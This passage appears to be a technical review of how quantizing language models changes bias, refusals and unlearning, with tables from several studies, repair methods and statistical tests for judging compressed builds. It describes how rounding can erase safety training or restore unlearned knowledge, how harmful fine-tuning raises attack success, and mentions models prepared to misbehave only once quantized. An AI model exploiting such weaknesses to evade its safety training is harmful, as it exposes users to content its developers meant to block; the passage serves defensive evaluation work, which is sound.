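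Across all questions, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal read this as a return to stereotypes from the model's early training, which later training had suppressed. A simpler explanation fits their figures at least as well. The 3-bit models seem to guess more often, and their extra guesses split about evenly between the person the stereotype fits and the person it doesn't. The share of "unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points, from 76.4% to 63.1%. Stereotyped answers account for only 6.7 of those points, so the other 6.6 must have gone to the person the stereotype doesn't fit. Among answers that named someone, the stereotyped share fell from about 74% to 66%. More guessing is still a harm, since a user gets more unfounded claims about people, but it isn't quite the same harm as a return to suppressed stereotypes.

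Rath and Maliakkal also argue that perplexity doesn't reveal the problem. They say in their abstract that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits, but the increases in their table range from 2.8 to 10.5%. At 3 bits it rose by 10 to 83%, enough to make a tester suspicious of all three builds.

The results don't match Ferrara's, where BBQ accuracy held at 97% down to 1.13 bits. Ferrara's model is newer and has four to seven times as many weights, and some of its builds kept sensitive layers at higher precision. Ferrara also suggests that BBQ questions may have been in the training data, in which case the score could reflect earlier exposure to the test. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so a good BBQ score for a large model is weak evidence about a small one.

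### Changes that cancel between groups

Flips can cancel out in a bias score as they do in accuracy, even when one group gets worse answers and another gets better ones. Suppose a test has 100 questions about older people and 100 about younger people:

| Questions about | Biased answers, original | Turned biased | Turned unbiased | Biased answers, quantized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older people | 20 | 13 | 3 | 30 |
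| Younger people | 20 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Both | 40 | 16 | 16 | 40 |

The overall rate of biased answers is 20% both before and after quantization. But 32 of the 200 answers have flipped, and older people now get three times as many biased answers as younger people.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They quantized each model in five ways, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits, and compared the answers on 13 bias datasets. After correction for multiple tests, only 11.4% of the average scores had changed significantly, and the changes went about equally in both directions. Where the average hadn't changed significantly, 13 to 14% of answers still flipped between biased and unbiased on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% did on a set of multi-turn conversations.

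The flip rates for free text are less reliable than those for multiple choice because a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, rated the free text. When Hua and colleagues checked its ratings, only 40 to 55% of the bias changes it reported on some datasets were correct, so they treat the flip rates there as upper limits.

Real models show the same split between groups. In quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased BBQ answers about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. Averaged over all ten models, the changes were only −1.1% and +1.6%. The paper also reports swings of −14.1% and +18.6% "within the same model", but according to its results section, one came from a model with 14 billion weights and the other from a model with half a billion. Picking the largest swings among many groups and quantized versions also exaggerates the typical effect, so a deployer should decide which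 groups to check before looking at the results.

Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the average scores, and the 4-bit methods changed 9 to 13%. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. The original model's confidence was a better predictor of which answers would change. On most datasets, under 2% of its most certain answers changed, compared with 10 to 20% of its least certain ones.

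### Deceptive requests

Quantization could also make a model more willing to help with deception, which is often less obviously harmful than the requests in a refusal test. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B at 16 bits and in three quantized builds. Each test had 300 items, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the replies:

| Build | Complied with deceptive requests | Complied with harmful requests | Followed explicit instructions | Handled everyday requests |
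|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit original | 42.7% | 14.7% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| INT8 | 47.0% | 13.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 45.3% | 11.0% | 77.7% | 62.3% |
| INT4 | 53.7% | 19.0% | 82.3% | 57.7% |

The INT4 build complied with 33 more of the 300 deceptive requests than the original did, an increase of 11 points. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once and give no confidence intervals, but a sample of this size gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 19 points. The increases for INT8 and AWQ could easily be due to chance, and so could the INT4 build's 4.3-point increase on harmful requests. In a second run with 426 harmful requests and a different judge, compliance was 35.9% for the original and 44.1% for INT4, which makes a real increase in compliance with harmful requests more likely.

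Since AWQ also uses 4-bit weights, the conversion method probably matters here, as it does for refusals in English. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that morally gray requests are more sensitive to rounding than flagrant ones, but this is only a hypothesis because it rests on one model and one run.

A high compliance rate can also mean that the model has stopped working. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at INT4, but 42% of the INT4 replies were so repetitive that Agnihotri and colleagues classed them as incoherent, up from 3.1%. At least about a fifth of all replies must therefore have counted as both compliant and incoherent. The same build solved 9.2% of short programming problems, down from 41.5%. A quick look at its replies would show that it is useless rather than dangerous.

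### Safety in Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, sent the same 315 harmful requests to three models in English, Korean and Arabic. Each model answered three times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated the replies as safe, unsafe or invalid. These are the safe shares for the originals, one 8-bit format and two 4-bit methods:

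| Model | Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B | 16-bit | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | FP8 | 92.4% | 48.5% | 57.7% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | FP8 | 82.3% | 14.6% | 30.4% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16-bit | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
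| | FP8 | 86.7% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

On average, the 4-bit builds lost 0.9 points in English, 5.7 in Korean and 6.5 in Arabic. All six did worse in both Korean and Arabic, while in English three improved slightly. The 8-bit builds, including two other 8-bit methods, lost about 0.1, 1.1 and 1.5 points. (These averages exclude Gemma with SmoothQuant, which produced only invalid replies.)

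The largest loss, 16.5 points in Arabic, comes from the GPTQ version of Llama, which may have had a separate fault. That version also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on an English multiple-choice safety test, although it complied with harmful English requests hardly more often. Without it, the average 4-bit losses are still 5.2 points in Korean and 4.5 in Arabic. Broken text could account for part of these losses, because nonsensical and irrelevant replies don't count as safe.

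For two of the three models, the gap between languages before quantization is much larger than any increase from quantization. The unquantized Llama model gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the Korean requests, so a deployer with Korean users would have to deal with that problem at any precision.

Ferrara's open-answer test weakly supports the same conclusion. The independent judge counted more stereotypes as compression increased in Russian, Japanese and Chinese, but not in English or German. The support is weak because the test used only about 40 prompts per language, and the prompts differed between languages.

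### Bias scores in five languages

Al Hakim and colleagues' fairness results don't support their claim that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety". One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, with 50% as the ideal. The 4-bit versions' scores in English and French changed by at most 1.6 points, about what chance would produce with 1,676 pairs, and some moved closer to 50%.

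The other test is a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. On ambiguous questions, its bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that contradict the stereotype. Apart from the broken Gemma build, no score moved by more than 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the largest change was in an 8-bit build. But the score doesn't change when a model guesses more often and splits the extra guesses evenly, which is roughly what Rath and Maliakkal's figures show. Testers should therefore also count the "unknown" answers.

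A third fairness test, on recognizing toxic comments about different groups, is hard to interpret because the paper gives two sets of results. In one, GPTQ lowers Llama's bias score by 0.002, and in the other by 0.121.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses by leaving some weights unrounded. Their method scores each weight by its estimated effect on the model's behavior on stereotyped sentences and harmful requests, minus its effect on general text. It measures each effect by the squared gradient, which is large when a small change in the weight would greatly change the model's error. The method keeps the 60% of weights with the highest scores at 16 bits and converts the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

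| Model | Language | 16-bit original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The protected builds recovered everything AWQ had lost in Korean and Arabic, and scored well above the original models. Keeping weights unchanged can't by itself raise Llama's safe replies in Korean from 15.2% to 66.1%, because even perfect protection would only reproduce the original model. The errors in the other 40% of the weights may have made the model refuse more of everything, or something else in the set-up may have changed. Measuring over-refusal would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Al Hakim and colleagues didn't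 do so. The model did remain helpful in English, where its answers to ordinary instructions didn't get worse.

The method also gives up most of the memory saving, because keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 averages at least 11.2 bits per weight. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to about 6.4 bits. At that level, Llama still complied with fewer harmful requests in English than the original did, but Al Hakim and colleagues report no Korean or Arabic results. An ordinary 8-bit build is smaller than the 11.2-bit version and loses only about a point in Korean, so it is the simpler choice for a deployer worried about other languages.

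## Why safety can change while ability holds, and how it can be repaired

A 4-bit build can keep its exam scores yet refuse less often, even though quantization software rounds every weight by the same rule. There are three plausible explanations. Safety training may change the weights so little that rounding erases the changes, converters may preserve behavior only on text with few harmful requests, and refusing may be only slightly more probable than complying at the first tokens of a reply. Direct evidence supports parts of the first two explanations, but the third is conjecture.

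### Training that rounding can undo

Late in its training, a chat model learns to refuse requests, and this stage may change each weight only slightly. In the earlier block of eight weights, the step between allowed values is 0.127 at 4 bits and 0.007 at 8 bits. Suppose safety training raised one weight from 0.300 to 0.310. At 4 bits both values round to two steps, so the stored weight is 0.254 with or without the training. At 8 bits they round to 43 and 44 steps, so the stored weight still reflects the training.

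Across many weights, rounding can preserve the average size of such a change while concentrating it in a small share of them. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a shift of 0.01 carries about 8% of them past a rounding threshold (0.01 ÷ 0.127), and each of those moves by 0.127. The average shift is still 0.01, but the model may not behave as it did before rounding.

The best evidence comes from unlearning, extra training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as a copyrighted book. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Some use gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. Others treat that text as an example of a bad answer. Most add a constraint to keep the model useful on other material.

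With that constraint, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. In one case on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unlearning changing the weights so little that most still round to the same values as the original model's. One standard benchmark uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate Meta used for Llama 3 8B. Training at a higher rate reduced the recovery, but the results were unstable and depended heavily on the settings.

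Later work supports the finding and proposes other remedies:

- Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, also found that typical unlearning updates are too small to cross rounding thresholds. They train the model's output scores to differ from the original's by at least half a quantization step. That step is a distance between weights, though, so the margin doesn't guarantee that any weight will cross a threshold.
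- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes unlearning through an adapter, a small set of added weights. *DurableUn* (2026) found that rounding an adapter's own weights to 4 bits can bring the knowledge back too. The method that forgot best before rounding was the most fragile. But a model with the adapter merged into it behaved differently, so this result doesn't carry over to ordinary 4-bit builds.
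- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose effect mostly survives. Its worst change at 4 bits was a rise from 19.4 to 28.8 on one measure of retained text. A 4-bit model retrained without the text scored 35.4.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights whose neighbors forget equally well, so that rounding does less harm. This reduced the recovery in its tests.

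None of this work measured how far refusal training moves the weights. Rounding to 4 bits doesn't usually erase that training, since most 4-bit chat models still refuse. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B even complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original. Rounding can undo a small, deliberate change to the weights, but it is unproven that this explains lost refusals in ordinary builds.

### Conversion on ordinary text

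A converter's objective is measured only on the calibration text, which usually contains few harmful requests, so a conversion that damages refusals can score as well as one that preserves them.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the objective while keeping the rest of the conversion fixed. Llama 3.1 8B was converted to W4A4 with 128 samples of Wikipedia text. Minimizing squared error gave 57.2% on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety, and minimizing KL divergence gave 58.0%. An objective designed to preserve safety training gave 60.1%, compared with 62.6% for the original model. The three builds differed by only about half a point on the MMLU exam, so the objective affects safety separately from general ability. But general ability also fell in this test, with all three builds scoring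 at least 5.5 points below the original on MMLU.

Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because plain rounding uses no sample text and still changed compliance in Kaya's tests.

*Q-resafe* seems to offer more dramatic evidence about the choice of data. It compares four methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Three of them (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA) fine-tune the model on a dataset as part of the conversion. These are the attack success rates for Llama at 4 bits, with a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same examples where the paper has one:

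| Data used for fine-tuning | 16-bit | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary conversations | not run | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 10 examples that train obedience | 68.2% | 75.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 50.0% | 77.4% | 71.2% | 85.3% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 80.3% | 81.9% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the original model's rate was 0.3%. On Gemma with 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit builds reached 66.0 to 75.9%, compared with 70.0% at 16 bits, so most of the increase on harmful data comes from the fine-tuning. For ordinary conversations there is no 16-bit comparison, so the table doesn't show the effect of rounding separately from that of training.

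The fourth method, AWQ, involves no fine-tuning. The paper compares the 4-bit AWQ build of Llama, which complied with 42.4% of harmful requests, with the original, which complied with 0.3%, but the AWQ figure comes from a test that varied the sampling settings to provoke harmful answers, and the original's figure does not. Under those same settings, the original complied with 18.2 to 29.8% of requests. The 4-bit build's rate was 4.5 to 17.3 points higher than that, and the 8-bit build's was 3.4 to 15.9 points higher. Other studies found almost no change in refusals at 8 bits, so something besides rounding may have affected these results.

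### A narrow lead at the first tokens

Suppose a model gives a refusing first word a probability of 52% and a complying one 48%. The refusing word leads by 0.08 in the model's scores (the logarithm of 0.52 ÷ 0.48), so rounding that shifts the scores by 0.1 toward compliance would put the complying word ahead. The rest of the reply would then probably follow from that word. At 95% and 5% the lead is 2.9, and the refusing word would stay ahead after the same shift. A model with wide leads on exam questions and narrow ones on some harmful requests could keep its exam results while its refusals changed.

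Larsen found that many harmful prompts draw refusals in some runs and compliance in others, which fits this idea. Kadadekar's probe of first-token uncertainty counts against it, because the results were no different for the dangerous builds. A direct test would measure refusal's lead over compliance on each request before quantization, then check whether the requests with narrow leads are the ones that flip.

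In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a quantized model still detects danger before it begins to answer. At each layer, they estimated which 100 vocabulary tokens the model was most ready to produce and counted how many were on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. They did this for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording.

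Their recognition score is the probability that a random harmful request produces a higher count than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means no recognition and 1 means perfect separation. A separate grader rated the models' replies to the harmful requests:

| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | INT8 | INT4 | Harmful replies, 16-bit | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
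| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal edited out | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 89.8% | 87.5% |

(The model with extra safety training usually calls a request illegal and then suggests an alternative. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader mistakes such replies for harmful ones.)

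INT8 left recognition almost unchanged. INT4 noticeably reduced it only in the smallest model, but that model gave slightly fewer harmful replies. INT4 also made words of compliance relatively more common on harmful requests in the three ordinary Qwen3 models. None of the three gave more harmful replies at INT4, though Prosvirnin and colleagues call this increase in words of compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models.

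The last row fits the idea that rounding undoes small changes. Someone had removed that model's refusals by editing its weights, and INT4 restored some of its recognition of danger, perhaps by partly undoing the edit. But its behavior hardly improved. Harmful replies fell by about nine out of 313, and a keyword rule found no refusals before or after quantization.

### Patching a finished build

The *Q-resafe* method retrains a quantized model to answer more like its original. It has three steps:

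1. Send the same prompts to both models, and label the original's reply as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the model's error, which estimates how much the weight matters for the reply.
3. Train the quantized model to make the preferred replies more likely than the rejected ones, changing only the highest-scoring weights and rounding the changes to the build's own format. Repeat the scoring from time to time.

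By default, the method changes 60% of the weights. The paper varied this share for 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, using ordinary conversations:

| Weights changed | Attack success rate | GPU hours | Conversation score, out of 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The method in the last row changes every weight, without selecting any, and has the lowest attack success rate. The difference between the first and last rows therefore doesn't prove, as the paper claims, that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial. The safety gain comes from the training, and selection saves nearly an hour of computing. Ordinary preference training on the same kind of data was just as effective, lowering the attack success rate of two other 4-bit builds to 1.5% and 2.4%, although it took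 9.6 and 3.8 GPU hours.

At the default setting, Gemma's attack success rate was 10.1%, close to the original model's 9.2%. On AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, Llama scored 71.4 before quantization and 69.7 after patching, while Gemma stayed within 0.2 points of its original score. The repair worked less well at lower precision, where Llama's attack success rate was 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. With harmful training data, the patched 4-bit Llama's rate was about 14%.

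The paper doesn't measure over-refusal, so the patched models may also decline more harmless requests. Both models are old and have only about 7 billion weights.

### Adding safety to the conversion

Wee and colleagues change the converter's objective, so there is no need to retrain the model afterwards. Their method compares the quantized model with both the chat model and the base model, which is the same model before it learned to follow instructions and refuse. The converter minimizes

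loss = KL(chat, quantized) − α × KL(base, quantized)

where each KL term is the divergence between the two models in brackets. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most, since safety training probably had its largest effect there. The probabilities in each set are rescaled to sum to 1, and α is 0.75.

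In a simple example, a reply can begin with one of two words, one refusing and one complying. The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8. A quantized model at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.05. The loss falls to −0.62 if the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but it falls further, to −0.98, at 0.9 and 0.1. The loss can therefore be lower for a model that refuses more than the original does. Wee and colleagues claim that a closely related version, with α at 1 and the whole vocabulary, is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model, but in this example that version also keeps falling as the probability of refusal rises above the chat model's. In practice, the converter can adjust only how it scales and rotates the numbers before rounding, which should limit the overshoot.

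These are the W4A4 results, with OSTQuant as the same conversion without the safety term. Ability is the average score on 11 standard tasks:

| Model | Safety: original | OSTQuant | New loss | Ability: original | OSTQuant | New loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

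The new loss recovered about half the lost safety score on Llama 3.1 but only 0.3 of 2.9 points on Qwen2. The gain on Llama 3.1 may be partly luck, because Wee and colleagues chose an α of 0.75 using the same test, and the score was 58.1 with α at 0.5 and 59.0 with α at 1. SafetyBench also measures whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, which isn't the same as refusing a request. However, a chart in the paper shows fewer successful attacks on Qwen2.

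Converting Llama 2 7B with this method took 26 minutes on one A100, only slightly longer than the 22 minutes for OSTQuant, and the result runs at the same speed. But the method requires the base model, which not every developer publishes. Wee and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion weights and did not test weight-only builds, the usual kind of 4-bit download.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair damage from fine-tuning. Training a chat model on a company's own data can weaken its refusals, especially if the data includes harmful examples. Before quantization, Tan and colleagues fit a linear classifier to each layer of the original chat model to separate the activations of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. They then choose the quantizer's scaling and clipping settings to keep each layer's output the same on harmless requests while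 moving the activations of harmful requests further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model tends to refuse.

They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, a tenth of them harmful, then converted them to W8A8:

| Model | Harmful score: fine-tuned | Q-realign | MMLU: fine-tuned | Q-realign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
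| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

The repair took 1.4 GPU hours for a 7-billion-weight model and 1.9 for the 9-billion-weight one on A6000 cards, and used 7 to 8 GB of memory. On a consumer RTX 4090, the smaller model took about 40 minutes. The main comparison leaves out a plain W8A8 build, but 8-bit rounding alone rarely changes refusals much, so most of the improvement probably comes from the added objective. That supports the idea that a converter's objective affects safety, but it doesn't show that *Q-realign* can restore refusals lost at 4 bits. A full test would also need to measure over-refusal, which MMLU doesn't measure.

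All the results for these three repairs come from their developers. Wee and colleagues criticize *Q-resafe* for needing extra data and being limited to weight-only builds, but they didn't rerun it, and Tan and colleagues don't compare their method with it either. A deployer who uses one of these methods should therefore test the repaired build as if it were a new model. It also matters where a model came from, because someone can prepare it to look safe at 16 bits and misbehave once quantized.

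## Testing whether a quantized model is close enough

Whoever deploys a quantized build, repaired or not, needs evidence that it is close enough to the original. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a test with few enough questions will almost never find a significant difference, however bad the build is. Suppose both models answer the same 100 questions, and the quantized build gets 8 wrong that the original got right and 2 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy is 6 points lower, but the usual significance test gives a p-value of 0.11, above the customary cutoff of 0.05. The same data are compatible with a true loss of about 12 points.

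The usual test is McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same items. It uses only the flips, the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Ten tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so the result above is weak evidence of a difference and even weaker evidence that there is none.

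### Setting a margin first

A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the quantized model is close enough to the original. Before testing, the deployer fixes the largest acceptable loss, called the non-inferiority margin. The quantized model passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

With *n* paired items, the standard error of the accuracy difference is roughly √(flip rate ÷ *n*). The 90% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The build passes at the one-sided 5% level if the interval's lower end is above the margin, so a build whose true loss equals the margin would pass only about 5% of the time.

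Two one-sided tests (TOST) also require that the quantized model not outperform the original by more than the margin, so the whole confidence interval must lie between, say, −2 and +2 points. For accuracy, most deployers need only the lower limit. Both limits make sense for measures such as the refusal rate on borderline requests, where a shift in either direction is unwelcome.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, a study of controlling quantized models by editing their activations, use three verdicts. A build is equivalent if the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin, meaningfully worse if it lies entirely beyond the margin on the losing side, and otherwise inconclusive. Here are the verdicts for 1,000 items, 60 flips and a 2-point margin:

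| Losses | Gains | Difference, points | 90% interval | Significant by McNemar's test? | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | −1.3 to +1.3 | no | equivalent |
| 35 | 25 | −1.0 | −2.3 to +0.3 | no | inconclusive |
| 47 | 13 | −3.4 | −4.7 to −2.1 | yes | worse |

McNemar's test gives the same answer for the first two rows, but only the first supports deployment.

### How many items it takes

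Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of items needed for a flip rate *f* and a margin *m* as

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*f* ÷ *m*)²

The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of passing a build that is truly as accurate as the original. With 6% of items flipping and a 2-point margin, *n* is 928. Other flip rates and margins give:

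| Flip rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1,237 | 310 | 138 |
| 6% | 3,710 | 928 | 413 |
| 12% | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 |
| 20% | 12,366 | 3,092 | 1,374 |

The number of items required doubles when the flip rate doubles and quadruples when the margin is halved. These counts assume a true difference of zero. If the build is actually 1 point worse, only 1 point separates it from the 2-point margin, and the requirement at 6% flips rises to about 3,700 items.

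Singh presents the formula as the sample size for a two-sided equivalence test, but it gives 80% power for only one of the two one-sided tests involved. With 928 items, a build with no true difference would pass both about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,285 items.

The flip rate depends on the benchmark. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public evaluation records, covering models from 1.3 to 405 billion weights. At the median flip rate for each benchmark, testing against a 2-point margin requires 2,164 items on MMLU, 1,184 on GSM8K and 749 on GPQA. GPQA is the hardest of the three for most models, but its median flip rate is only 4.8%, compared with 14.0% on MMLU.

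Many of the tests described earlier were too small for a 2-point margin. At a flip rate of 4.8%, GPQA Diamond's 198 questions can support a margin of only about 4 points. Kadadekar's 220 harmful requests can also support only about 4 points if 6% of the replies flip.

Pairing the items reduces the number needed from 7,727 to 2,164. The larger number applies when a comparison uses only the two models' overall MMLU scores, as if they came from separate sets of questions.

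### Harms too rare to appear in the test

For a rare but serious failure, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon, an absolute limit is more useful than a difference from the original. If a model fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

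After 300 prompts with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a service that receives 50,000 similar requests would fail on about 500 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. If one of the 300 prompts fails, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure and that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. People who try to get past a model's refusals choose their prompts for that purpose, so the real failure rate may be much higher.

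### An audit of published claims

Singh also checked whether published claims of equivalence rest on large enough tests. The audit covered method papers, official model cards and the documentation of serving software. Singh included a source if there was a claim in its text or a table caption that a compressed model's quality was the same as the original's or negligibly different. Singh fixed the rules and the list of 17 claims before computing any results, then dropped one claim because the recorded quotation didn't appear in the source.

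None of the remaining 16 sources set a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited their own measurements, such as the percentage of the original model's score that the quantized model kept. None released its item-by-item answers for those tasks, so outsiders could not count the flips or run a paired test.

Singh therefore applied a 2-point margin to all of them and estimated their flip rates from similar models in the public records. Five claims couldn't be assessed, mostly because the source left out the sample size, the original model's score or any readable numbers. Ten of the other 11 came from tests with enough items. The exception was the GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 items when an estimated 2,010 were needed. Its test would have been large enough if the true flip rate was below 11.9% instead of the assumed 13.0%.

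The usual evaluations are mostly large enough for a 2-point margin, but the audit doesn't show that any of the claims are true, because a large enough test can still find that the build is worse. The audit's result also depends on which margin is used. Singh once used each source's own largest reported loss as its margin, which made the evaluations behind four claims too small, but later withdrew that analysis because a measured loss isn't a margin.

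Most of the 1,707 public comparisons can't settle the question either way:

| | Community builds of 2023 models | Llama 3.1 builds from Neural Magic and Red Hat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because 11 comparisons had a real difference smaller than 2 points, so they count in both of the first two rows. The results would look better if the records didn't split some benchmarks by subject, which leaves few questions in each comparison.

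Choosing between two 4-bit builds can take even more test questions than comparing one of them with the original. Singh made GPTQ and AWQ builds of four models, using five samples of calibration text from the same source. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. On GSM8K, the GPTQ and AWQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points on average, but 17.7% of the answers flipped between them. By Singh's formula, showing that the two builds are equivalent to within 2 points would take 2,730 questions, and the test had 1,000.

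Singh has released the flipeval software, the tables of required sample sizes, and the item-by-item results. Under the accompanying reporting standard, publishers should declare a margin, run the paired test, report flips beside the change in accuracy, state how many items the test needed, and release the individual answers.

### Differences that don't come from quantization

A paired test attributes every flip to quantization, but some answers change when the weights stay the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how many. They used Clef-flash (9 billion weights) and Clef (27 billion), two models from Cloudflare that pick one option from a fixed list, for example to classify a customer's request. Each model answered the same 2,400 questions under different conditions on one NVIDIA DGX Spark. The table counts every changed answer,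 including changes from one wrong answer to another:

| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, Transformers to llama.cpp, 16-bit | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, Transformers to vLLM, 16-bit | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel (the routine that computes one type of layer) | 10 | 14 |
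| **16-bit to Q8_0, both in llama.cpp** | 21 | 25 |
| **16-bit to FP8, both in vLLM** | 51 | 39 |
| **16-bit to Q4_K_M, both in llama.cpp** | 139 | 84 |
| **16-bit to NVFP4, both in vLLM** | 139 | 136 |

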